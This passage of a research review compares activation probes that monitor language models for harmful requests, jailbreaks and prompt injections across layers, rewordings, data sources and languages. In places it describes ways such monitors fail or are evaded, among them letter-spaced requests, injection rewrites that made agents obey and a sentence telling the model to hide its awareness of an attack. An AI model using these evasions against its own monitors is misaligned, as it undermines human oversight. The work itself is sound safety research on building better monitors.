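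These logistic probes falsely flagged none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so probes don't always have the 40–80% false-positive rates that Wang and colleagues found. Passing XSTest doesn't prove much, though. Schwarz also trained two text classifiers on only word or character frequencies, and they falsely flagged no more than 5% of the safe prompts. On the matched pairs, these classifiers' AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing. All of the activation probes did better than the text classifiers on these pairs, which is good evidence that the probes detected something beyond vocabulary.

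Schwarz put a space between every letter of the requests and applied a probe at layer 47 of Qwen2.5-32B (75% depth). The share of harmful requests caught at the probe's threshold fell from 94.7% to 58.3%, and its ranking of requests also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.824 to 0.732. When asked directly, the model still picked the more harmful request in a pair 98% of the time. However, the probe covered only the first 64 tokens, and the spacing made every request longer than that, so some of the loss may come from text the probe never covered.

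### Training the probe on better examples

Training a new probe on matched pairs helped, as expected if the original probe had the wrong direction. Schwarz reports AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs in the three smaller models, and the same probes reached 0.930–0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate the two kinds of request, but training on the original data had not produced a probe that used it.

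Some of this improvement may come from quirks in how the pairs were written, since matching topics removes one shortcut but can leave others. In the paper's earlier version, linear probes trained on pairs scored 0.895–0.929, but only 0.720–0.780 when the test pairs came from a different batch of generated text. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful requests, the probes also flagged 80–93% of XSTest's safe prompts.

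A different method avoided training on the pairs altogether. Schwarz collected 3,008 manually reviewed requests, harmful and harmless, in 43 categories and fitted what is called a whitened mean-difference probe:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

The part in brackets is the ordinary mean-difference direction, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each group of requests. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons other than harm, possibly including topic. On the 70 matched pairs, this probe's AUROC was 0.945–0.974. With a threshold set in advance, it caught 94–97% of the harmful requests and falsely flagged 16–26% of the harmless ones.

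That is far better than 69–99%, but still too many false alarms for a monitor that acts alone. Schwarz chose the method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The training data and the formula also changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Together, they made much more difference than moving the Llama probe between 34% and 47% depth, or Wang and colleagues' probes between the middle and last layers.

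### A peak that followed prompt structure

Some researchers do report a peak around or beyond the middle of the model. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for harmful prompts without training a probe. At eight depths in each of three models, they applied the model's final output matrix directly to the activations, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a rough prediction of the next token before the model has finished computing it. They then calculated the prediction's entropy, which is high when many tokens seem plausible:

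H = −Σ p log p

The paper's best measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma). The table shows the measure's AUROC, averaged over six pairings of harmful and harmless collections.

| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.577 | 0.750 | 0.545 |
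| 11–14% | 0.931 | 0.707 | 0.590 |
| 25–28% | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.660 |
| 39–42% | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.680 |
| 53–56% | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.730 |
| 68–69% | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| 81–83% | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.695 |
| Last layer | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.656 |

Nikolenko and colleagues place the signal at roughly 50–85% depth, a range that includes much of the last third. But on Llama the measure is almost flat from 12% to 81%, and only Gemma has a distinct peak. The best depth also depends on the measure. With Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt, it is 81% in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 54% in Gemma.

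A result in the appendix suggests that the harmful and harmless prompt collections differed in some very simple way. At Llama's first layer, the prompt's highest entropy separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.930, close to monotonicity's best. Prompt length could partly explain this, since a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value.

They then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with the harmless half of JailbreakBench, whose prompts are close to harmful requests in topic and phrasing. One, for example, asks for a fictional biography of somebody who commits identity theft. At about 69% depth, the mean AUROC of monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. Against the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, the AUROC on Llama was 0.090, so the harmless prompt scored higher in about nine out of ten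 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

A shifted threshold can't explain the drop in AUROC from 0.941 to 0.348, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Reversing the score would raise 0.348 to 0.652, but it would also lower the original 0.941 to 0.059. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how prompts are built, not whether they are harmful. The best layer in the table above is therefore the best one for detecting that structure. The paper gives results for the harder test at only one depth, so another layer might have preserved more of the ranking, and the best layer for hard negatives could be later than the best one for easy negatives.

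## Which layers hold up when requests are reworded or come from a new source?

The most robust layer varies with the model, the type of attack and the harmless examples in the test. Probes in the first few layers usually transfer worst, and the last layer often does slightly worse than the layers just before it. Most of this evidence comes from testing probes on prompts from new sources, which differ in topic and format as well as wording. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that paraphrases harmful requests and compares probes at early, middle and late layers.

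### Paraphrase tests cover one layer each

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which examines how giving a model a persona changes its resistance to jailbreaks, comes closest to answering this question. Its probes had almost the same AUROC at three depths of Llama-2-13B: 0.971 at layer 4 of 40 (10%), 0.976 at layer 16 (40%) and 0.974 at layer 32 (80%). Its paraphrase test used only a late layer of the smaller Llama-2-7B. For ten wordings of each persona, the test measured where the activations fell along the refusal direction, which tracks how likely the model is to refuse. Rewording a persona moved the activations much less than changing the persona did. But the test didn't reword the harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many reworded requests a monitor would miss.

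Two paraphrase tests on other subjects gave very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for a direction that separates honest from dishonest models' activations. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, which is close to guessing. Swapping a few words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back (to 0.587 and 0.579 in Llama-3.1-8B). If wording were the only cause, the lighter change should have lowered it less, so something else may have contributed, such as the paraphrased questions also being new ones.

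*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a classifier at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2-7B to detect whether answers were correct. Its AUROC was 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. The paraphrases only added stock phrases such as "Simply put" to the start of answers, so this was a much milder test. Neither study compares layers under paraphrase or is about harm.

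### Leaving out a whole dataset

Tests on new sources are more common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email, to hijack the model.

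Fomin tested a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which scores the probe on each dataset after training it only on the others. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The 0.912 figure pools scores from separately trained probes, so differences in their scales could explain some of the drop. They can't explain all of it, because accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On jayavibhav, where about half the prompts are malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% on held-out prompts to 69.1% when the probe was trained without that dataset. On SafeGuard, another mixed collection, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

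Cross-validation is so much easier because a probe can use a prompt's source to predict its label. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe can label prompts from those 11 datasets correctly by recognising the source, without detecting harm. Wang and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in probes that learn the wording of harmful prompts.

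*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that AdvBench's harmful prompts all end in punctuation, while Alpaca's harmless ones almost never do. Checking for final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so the study removed it before training its probes.

### Source is readable at every depth tested

Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from based on its activations. It was right 89.1% of the time at layer 31 and 86.4% at layer 27. It reached 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer 27 activation into a small number of active features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

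Those are both late layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares an early-layer probe at layer 8 with a mid-layer probe at layer 16. Each probe produces one score, and the study measured how well that score separated two pairs of groups.

| Groups to separate | Early-layer probe | Mid-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |

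The early probe's score separated the two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The mid-layer probe did the reverse, which fits the middle-layer hypothesis. But its AUROC between the two harmless collections was 0.792, still far above chance (0.5), so moving to a middle layer reduced the effect of source without removing it.

It is also hard to remove by editing the activations. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and deleted them at the last layer. This lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for deleting 16 random directions. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on a collection of injections in tool outputs. Some of the directions that identify a source evidently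 also help identify an attack. Six other standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, changed average accuracy by a point or less.

### What produces the late-layer lead

Fomin also tested probes at five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using the last token of the user's message. Accuracy was 71.6% at layer 19 and 82.3% at layer 27, which appears to clearly favor late layers. David and colleagues cite this sweep to support their choice of the last layer.

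Most of that gap comes from BIPIA, a dataset of emails, code and tables, nearly all with an instruction hidden at the end. It supplies 15,000 prompts, or 14.3% of the benchmark, and accuracy on it was 7.4% at layer 19 and 59.9% at layer 27. Weighted by BIPIA's share of the benchmark, that 52.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 10.7 points between the two layers. Nearly all the rest comes from LLMail, a dataset of emails with hidden instructions, and Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. The first column of scores below is Fomin's weighted average, and the other two are recalculated from the accuracy and size of each dataset.

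| Layer (relative depth) | All datasets | Without BIPIA | Also without LLMail and Mosscap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (63%) | 71.6% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| 23 (75%) | 71.9% | 82.6% | 87.8% |
| 25 (81%) | 74.2% | 84.2% | 87.2% |
| 27 (88%) | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| 31 (100%) | 81.8% | 85.0% | 87.7% |

Without BIPIA, layer 27 leads layer 19 by 3.8 points. Without all three datasets, the five layers are within 1.2 points of one another. Dropping datasets after seeing their scores is a bad way to choose a layer, and BIPIA matters a great deal to a company worried about injected emails. But the later layers' lead has little to do with monitoring users' own requests.

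Even on BIPIA, the size of the lead is uncertain. About 95% of its prompts are attacks, so the layer 19 probe, with 7.4% accuracy, caught at most 8% of them. Accuracy jumped from 14.2% at layer 25 to 59.9% at layer 27, so a shifted threshold may explain part of the difference. AUROC at each layer would settle this, but Fomin reports only accuracy for BIPIA.

### Harmful requests and jailbreaks alone

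Four of Fomin's datasets are closer to what a harm monitor has to catch. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, and Yanismiraoui contains jailbreaks in several languages. Fomin also ran a smaller comparison on Llama-3.3-70B between one layer from the middle third and the last layer. The table gives the probe's accuracy on each dataset when it had not trained on that dataset.

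| Dataset | 8B, layer 19 (63%) | 8B, layer 27 (88%) | 8B, layer 31 (100%) | 70B, layer 50 (64%) | 70B, layer 79 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 93.5% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| HarmBench | 45.5% | 44.8% | 42.8% | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 80.8% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Yanismiraoui | 59.0% | 61.4% | 55.8% | 50.2% | 77.5% |

In the 8B model, the middle layer (19) caught more attacks than the last layer (31) on all four datasets, by 2 to 3 points. In the 70B model, the last layer (79) beat the middle one (50) on all four, by less than a point on two of them and by 27 points on Yanismiraoui. Different thresholds don't seem to explain either result, because the layer that caught more attacks also raised fewer false alarms. On the five harmless datasets, the 8B probes falsely flagged 6.3% of prompts at layer 19 and 6.8% at layer 31, while the 70B probes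 falsely flagged 6.2% at layer 50 and 4.8% at layer 79.

The 70B model's overall averages are nearly tied, at 83.0% for the middle layer (50) and 82.5% for the last layer (79), because of BIPIA. That dataset produced most of the late-layer lead in the other Llama model, but here it favours the middle layer, by 59.5% to 42.1%. Without it, the last layer leads by 90.1% to 87.3%.

These results are only limited evidence about the hypothesis, because they cover just one layer from the middle third of each model, near the upper edge of that third, and no early layers. The choice among these layers may also be secondary, since none of the five probes caught much more than half of the HarmBench requests.

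In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) repeated leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 benchmarks of chat prompts, without BIPIA or LLMail. In three models, they compared the last layer with one about 85–88% of the way through, using four ways of combining activations across all tokens. With nothing added to the prompt, the earlier layer had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its average lead was 2.9 points in Gemma-4-12B, about 1 point in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 points in Qwen3.5-9B.

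This comparison is more reliable than the sweep on whether to use the last layer, because it uses AUROC and no single dataset dominates the average. It is also consistent with the DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase results, where similarity clearly fell only at the last layer. But both layers compared are late, so it can't show whether a middle layer would have done better than either.

### Prompt injection has no common best depth

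Studies of prompt injection have tested more layers. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of eight models. The models acted as agents in simulated workplaces, using tools to read content such as emails and web pages. Each probe had to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of task suite, attack and agent instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new.

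| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | 0.948 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | 0.960 |

Only one of the eight models peaked in the middle third. The table makes the differences between layers look larger than they are, because the best layer can be barely better than many others. In Qwen3-8B, probes at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 scored between 0.948 and 0.972 in a training run twice as long, close to the 0.976 at layer 34. Dong and colleagues also chose each best layer using the same data they scored it on, which favours layers that did well by chance.

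The layer matters much more in Qwen3.5-9B. At one token position near the start of the model's reply, AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.982 on the training data and 0.718 on the new combinations, where the best layer, layer 2, reached 0.926. Nearly every layer must have scored very well in training, so anyone choosing a layer from those scores would have had little warning that most layers transferred badly.

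Dong and colleagues also ran what may be the closest test to paraphrasing across layers. They had a language model rewrite injected tool results until the agent obeyed them. For example, one injection ordered the agent to ignore its instructions and visit a website. The rewrite suggested that the agent use only the article at that address to write an accurate summary. Without retraining, the best probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.999 on such rewrites and was again at layer 34. The best probe on Gemma-4-31B scored 0.992, but at layer 7 rather than layer 53.

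A second test makes it doubtful that early layers are more robust to rewording in Gemma. Dong and colleagues appended one sentence to every injection in the original test set, telling the model not to encode its awareness of the attack. Gemma's best layer again moved from 53 to 7, while its top score hardly changed, from 0.951 to 0.956. Layers 7 and 53 may be nearly tied, so that a small change in the test determines which one scores higher. The study gives only the best layer's score for these tests, so the size of layer 7's lead is unknown.

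Dong and colleagues also selected rewrites that fooled the agent, without trying to fool the probe, so the rewrites were easier to detect than those of real attackers trying to evade a monitor. An injection probe can succeed by detecting that an email contains instructions, but this wouldn't separate harmful user requests from harmless ones, which are also full of instructions.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a harder negative for each attack, a clean twin, and tests whether probes can tell the two apart in unseen applications. The earliest layers transferred worst. The middle layer was the best choice in Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma-4. Its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's in two Nemotron models and 0.08 below in Qwen3.5, where the best layers were early.

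Qwen3.5 is unusual in both studies, but their results differ for the other three model families they share, which peaked in late layers for Dong and colleagues and in middle layers here. One likely reason is the choice of harmless examples. Dong and colleagues compared turns that contained an injection with turns that didn't, which can differ in many other ways. Clean twins remove most of those differences. If that is the explanation, the middle layers did best on the part of the task that matters most. But the studies also differ in their training data and applications, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

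### Flat profiles and a valley in small models

The widest survey of layers for harmful requests is Llorente-Saguer's 12-model study, the one that removed the full stops. It covered base, chat-tuned and refusal-removed versions of four small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. At each layer, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, using the highest value of each activation coordinate across all the tokens in a prompt.

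In three of the four families, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, AUROC passed 0.92 in the early layers and stayed high in later ones. The layers that did best on validation data ranged from about a third of the way through Llama-3.2 to near the end of two versions of Qwen3.5, but their exact positions mean little because AUROC was so similar across layers.

Qwen2.5 was the exception, and it fits poorly with the middle-layer hypothesis. AUROC fell below 0.80 somewhere between layers 2 and 20 of 24, a range that includes the whole middle third, and the direction worked well only near the last layer. All three versions of the model showed this pattern.

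A different kind of probe did work in those middle layers, with an AUROC above 0.95 throughout. It scored each prompt by the angle θ between its activation h and the probe's direction w. An ordinary linear probe also depends on the length of the activation:

w·h = |w| |h| cos θ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w has length 1. A harmful prompt has an activation of length 10 with cos θ = 0.5, so it scores 5. A harmless prompt has an activation of length 20 with cos θ = 0.3, so it scores 6. The ordinary probe wrongly ranks the harmless prompt higher, while ranking by angle gives the correct order. Varying activation lengths may partly explain the valley, but the study also trained the angle-based direction separately, so length may not be the full explanation. Either way, the middle layers of Qwen2.5 contained information about harm that the ordinary probe did not use.

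The flat profiles are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The test set included three sources the probes had not trained on (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest), but 370 of its 670 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, so a layer that transferred poorly could still get a good overall score. The probes transferred well at the chosen layers, where average AUROC on the two new harmful collections was between 0.961 and 0.979, but the other layers have no separate figures for these collections.

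In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes on Llama-3.1-8B were accurate at nearly every layer on familiar data, apart from a dip at layer 2. The probes that used the residual stream averaged 89% accuracy on the ordinary test set but 60% on data from a different distribution.

### Choosing the layer on unfamiliar wording

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested how well each layer performed on unfamiliar prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided them into eight groups by type, such as figurative language or historical events, and held out each group in turn for a final test. To choose the layer for that test, Tsatsos trained a mean-difference probe at every layer on six of the remaining seven groups and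 scored it on the seventh, repeating this until each of the seven had been scored once.

| Base model | Layers chosen | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17–19 seven times, 27 once | 64–71%, once 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–23 | 41–75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27–45 | 58–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 six times, 29 and 47 once each | 69%, once 47% and once 75% |

This procedure never chose a layer from the first third of a model. Since vocabulary alone was a poor guide to the label, this is good evidence against using early layers to detect harm in chat requests. It doesn't favour the middle third over the last, because many of the chosen layers were on or beyond the boundary between them. Changing one of the seven groups also moved the choice by up to 11 layers in Llama and 18 in Qwen2.5-14B.

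Tsatsos then fixed one layer for each model, the median of the layers chosen earlier, and tested the probes on OR-Bench, a collection by different authors that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. AUROC fell from 0.878–0.931 on the unseen XSTest groups to 0.747 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.702 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B. The Llama probe scored barely higher than a classifier that used only spelling patterns in the text, which scored 0.640.

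Thresholds transferred even less well. When Tsatsos set them to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The experiment tested only one layer per model on OR-Bench, so probes at another layer might have transferred better.

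## Do probes trained on English still work on other languages and encoded text?

English-trained probes usually work in widely used languages. In languages with little training data, they can still separate harmful requests from everyday ones, but they do much worse when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The probes fail on encoded text unless the model can decode it. Few researchers have compared layers on translated text, but the best evidence points to layers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the model.

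### Low refusal rates don't mean the signal is missing

Chatbots often answer harmful requests in Swahili or Amharic that they would refuse in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured this in 23 languages with three chat-tuned models. The paper grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

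This could happen because the activations contain no usable sign of harm, or because they contain one that fails to trigger a refusal. A monitor can help only in the second case. To find out which was true, Aziz and colleagues built a mean-difference probe from last-token activations in the ten high-resource languages and applied its direction to the others. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the weakest. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, so a threshold set on the high-resource languages could miss them. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language often improved detection.

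They used one layer per model, chosen because removing the probe's direction from the activations there reduced refusals most. This was layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (54% depth), layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (48%) and layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (31%). Removing the direction at these layers cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two. Removing it outside a band of middle layers had much less effect. The direction at these depths therefore influences refusal, but another layer could be better for detecting harm. Llama had the shallowest layer and the least reliable transfer, but with only one layer per model, we can't tell whether depth was the reason.

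### Harder negatives change the result

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, so most look nothing like harmful requests. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether English-trained probes also transfer when the harmless prompts are harder to tell from harmful ones. They translated English prompts into nine languages with a small translation model, then ran the originals and translations through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. At each layer, they trained a logistic probe on the last token of the English prompts only.

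Both tests had 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The easy test took its harmful prompts from AdvBench and its harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard test used the unsafe and safe requests in XSTest. The paper at one point describes all the XSTest prompts as safe, which seems to be a slip, because 200 of the 450 are unsafe. Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one. The table gives the probes' AUROC in each language.

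| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
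| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, the mean drop in score from easy to hard negatives was 0.017 in the high-resource languages (French, Spanish and Mandarin), 0.042 in the mid-resource ones (Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi) and 0.276 in the low-resource ones (Telugu, Swahili and Amharic). On Aya, the drops were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. Qwen's score on hard negatives in Amharic has a 95% confidence interval of 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

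The easy scores on Aya come from layer 3 of 32. The English-trained probe scored 0.977 on Telugu there, but it seems unlikely that a model has matched Telugu sentences to their English meanings that early. A cue that survives translation, such as length or final punctuation, would explain the score better. Final punctuation reveals the label in the English versions, and a translator would usually keep it.

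### Bad translations and broken-up words

Poor translation could produce the same pattern without any weakness in the model, but overall translation quality can't explain why AUROC on Qwen dropped much more for Telugu (0.208) than for Arabic (0.039) or Vietnamese (0.019). Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100. Amharic had the lowest score, 55.5.

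This control could still miss translation errors that change a prompt's label. The label of an XSTest prompt may depend on a single word, such as the object of "kill", which could be a person or a Python process. If the translator gets that word wrong, chrF hardly changes because the rest of the sentence still matches. Having native speakers check the translations would be more convincing.

Tokenisation is another possible cause. Qwen's tokeniser uses 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English prompt, but 1.07 in Mandarin. When a word is split into many pieces, less of its meaning may reach the last token. Across the nine languages, the correlation between tokens per word and the AUROC drop was 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya.

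Balani and Panda also tested whether resource level predicted the drop after controlling for these factors. With chrF held constant, the correlation was about 0.70 on both models. With tokens per word also held constant, it fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither figure was statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resource level and tokenisation. Hindi is a counterexample to the tokenisation theory on Qwen, where it needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16) but had a drop of only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. On Aya, Hindi needs only about half as many tokens per word as Amharic, so its small drop there fits the theory.

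### Two readings that can both be right

Aziz and colleagues blame calibration for many of the refusal failures, whereas Balani and Panda argue that the representation of harm itself gets worse. Their results conflict less than their explanations do. As an invented example, suppose a monitor's threshold is 3. In English, a request for a bomb recipe scores 5, a question about killing a Python process scores 1 and a request for a bread recipe scores −2. In Swahili, the same three prompts score 1, 1 and −4.

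The monitor misses the Swahili bomb request. Lowering the threshold to 0 catches it without flagging the bread recipe, the kind of fix Aziz and colleagues found. But no threshold can separate the bomb request from the Python question, which is the failure Balani and Panda found. Amharic's 0.561 is an AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds, so a shifted threshold can't explain it.

Neither result shows whether the activations for low-resource languages contain the distinction. Balani and Panda never trained a probe on the target languages. In English, probes that failed on matched pairs of requests did well after retraining on such pairs, and training on Amharic might improve a probe in the same way. Aziz and colleagues estimated directions from target-language examples, but with few examples these directions usually did worse than the recalibrated high-resource direction, and the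 tests used only easy negatives.

Other encouraging results also rely on easy negatives. Aziz and colleagues tested their probes on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers. With one harmful and one harmless example in the target language, the best Gemma probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933, and the best Llama probe reached 0.765. The harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. *Segment-Level Coherence* reports that a probe for biological-weapons requests, trained only on English, had an AUROC of 0.9988 on English conversations and 0.9966 on non-English ones. Training on all the languages raised the non-English score only to 0.9974. But the harmless conversations came from WildChat, and the non-English score pools all the other languages, so a poor score in one rare language could go unnoticed.

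The easy result has some value for a monitor with a second-stage classifier. Most Swahili traffic is presumably ordinary conversation, so a recalibrated probe could pass most of it and send the rest to the classifier. A probe acting alone would wrongly flag many innocent questions that contain alarming words, or miss harmful requests if its builder raised the threshold to avoid these false flags.

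### Why the best layer moved

The best layer in Balani and Panda's experiment moved a long way when the negatives became hard. They chose it by cross-validation on English.

| Model | Best layer, easy negatives | Best layer, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 of 28 (46%) | 23 of 28 (82%) |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 3 of 32 (9%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

They suggest that a model needs more computation to represent harm than to represent a surface cue. Tsatsos's experiments on XSTest broadly support this, since they never selected a layer from the first third of a model.

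The exact positions of the best layers mean much less. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, AUROC is computed over 50,000 pairs, and a score that rounds to 1.000 means at most 25 are in the wrong order. Many layers probably come close to this on easy negatives, since even Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes did well on similar data. A few pairs could therefore decide whether layer 3 or layer 13 scores best. The hard English scores are also near the ceiling. Qwen's 0.997 corresponds to about 150 wrongly ordered pairs, so layers just before or after layer 23 may have done almost as well.

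The different layers also complicate the comparison between easy and hard negatives. Amharic's score on Qwen drops from 0.977 to 0.561, but the test prompts, the probe and the layer all change between the two results. Layer 23 could be good for English and bad for Amharic. We can't check this from the paper, because Balani and Panda ran their English probes at every layer but report scores for other languages only at the layer that was best for English.

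The hard-negative layers were at quite different depths in the two models, 82% and 63%, but the mean AUROC in the three low-resource languages was nearly the same, at 0.713 on Qwen and 0.706 on Aya. This makes a badly chosen layer less likely to be the main cause, but ruling it out would require applying the same hard-negative probes to each language at every layer.

### What layer sweeps across languages found

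Dong and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between languages at every layer of Qwen3-8B, though only for prompt injection and only between English and Chinese. They translated their simulated workplaces into Chinese and trained probes in each language. Layers 23 to 26 of 36 (64–72% depth) transferred best in both directions. At layer 25, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, while the Chinese-trained probe had 0.976 on Chinese and 0.953 on English.

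Layer 34 had the highest AUROC on English alone, at 0.976. Choosing it over the layers that transferred best between languages would have raised the English score by only 0.001. Part of the transfer loss may come from the agents sometimes behaving differently in Chinese, rather than from the language itself. About 12% of the matched decision points had different labels in the two languages. Chinese is also a high-resource language, so the sweep provides little evidence about low-resource languages such as Amharic.

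Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose a layer by how similarly the model represented translations. Their score compares each English sentence e with its translation t and with translations of other sentences, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

U = average cos(eᵢ, tᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, tⱼ), with j ≠ i

The second term is needed because unrelated sentences can also have similar activations. If translations have a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.7, U is only 0.1. In Llama-3.3-70B, average U over 53 languages was highest at layer 57 of 81 (70%). This is just inside the last third of the model, although Verma and colleagues call it a middle layer. It is close to the best layers in the English–Chinese sweep and to the three-quarters depth where earlier work found the strongest correlations between languages.

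Their harm classifier, a small neural network that averaged layer 57 activations over all tokens, was 86.22% accurate across the 53 languages. Its training data covered half the languages, so this result doesn't show how well English-only training works. A high U also doesn't guarantee good harm detection, because the score depends on the whole meaning of a sentence and harm may be only a small part of it.

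*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a related test, in which sparse autoencoder features that indicated toxic text in English worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, and the best layers were deeper. A layer that suits a small model may therefore be too early in a larger one.

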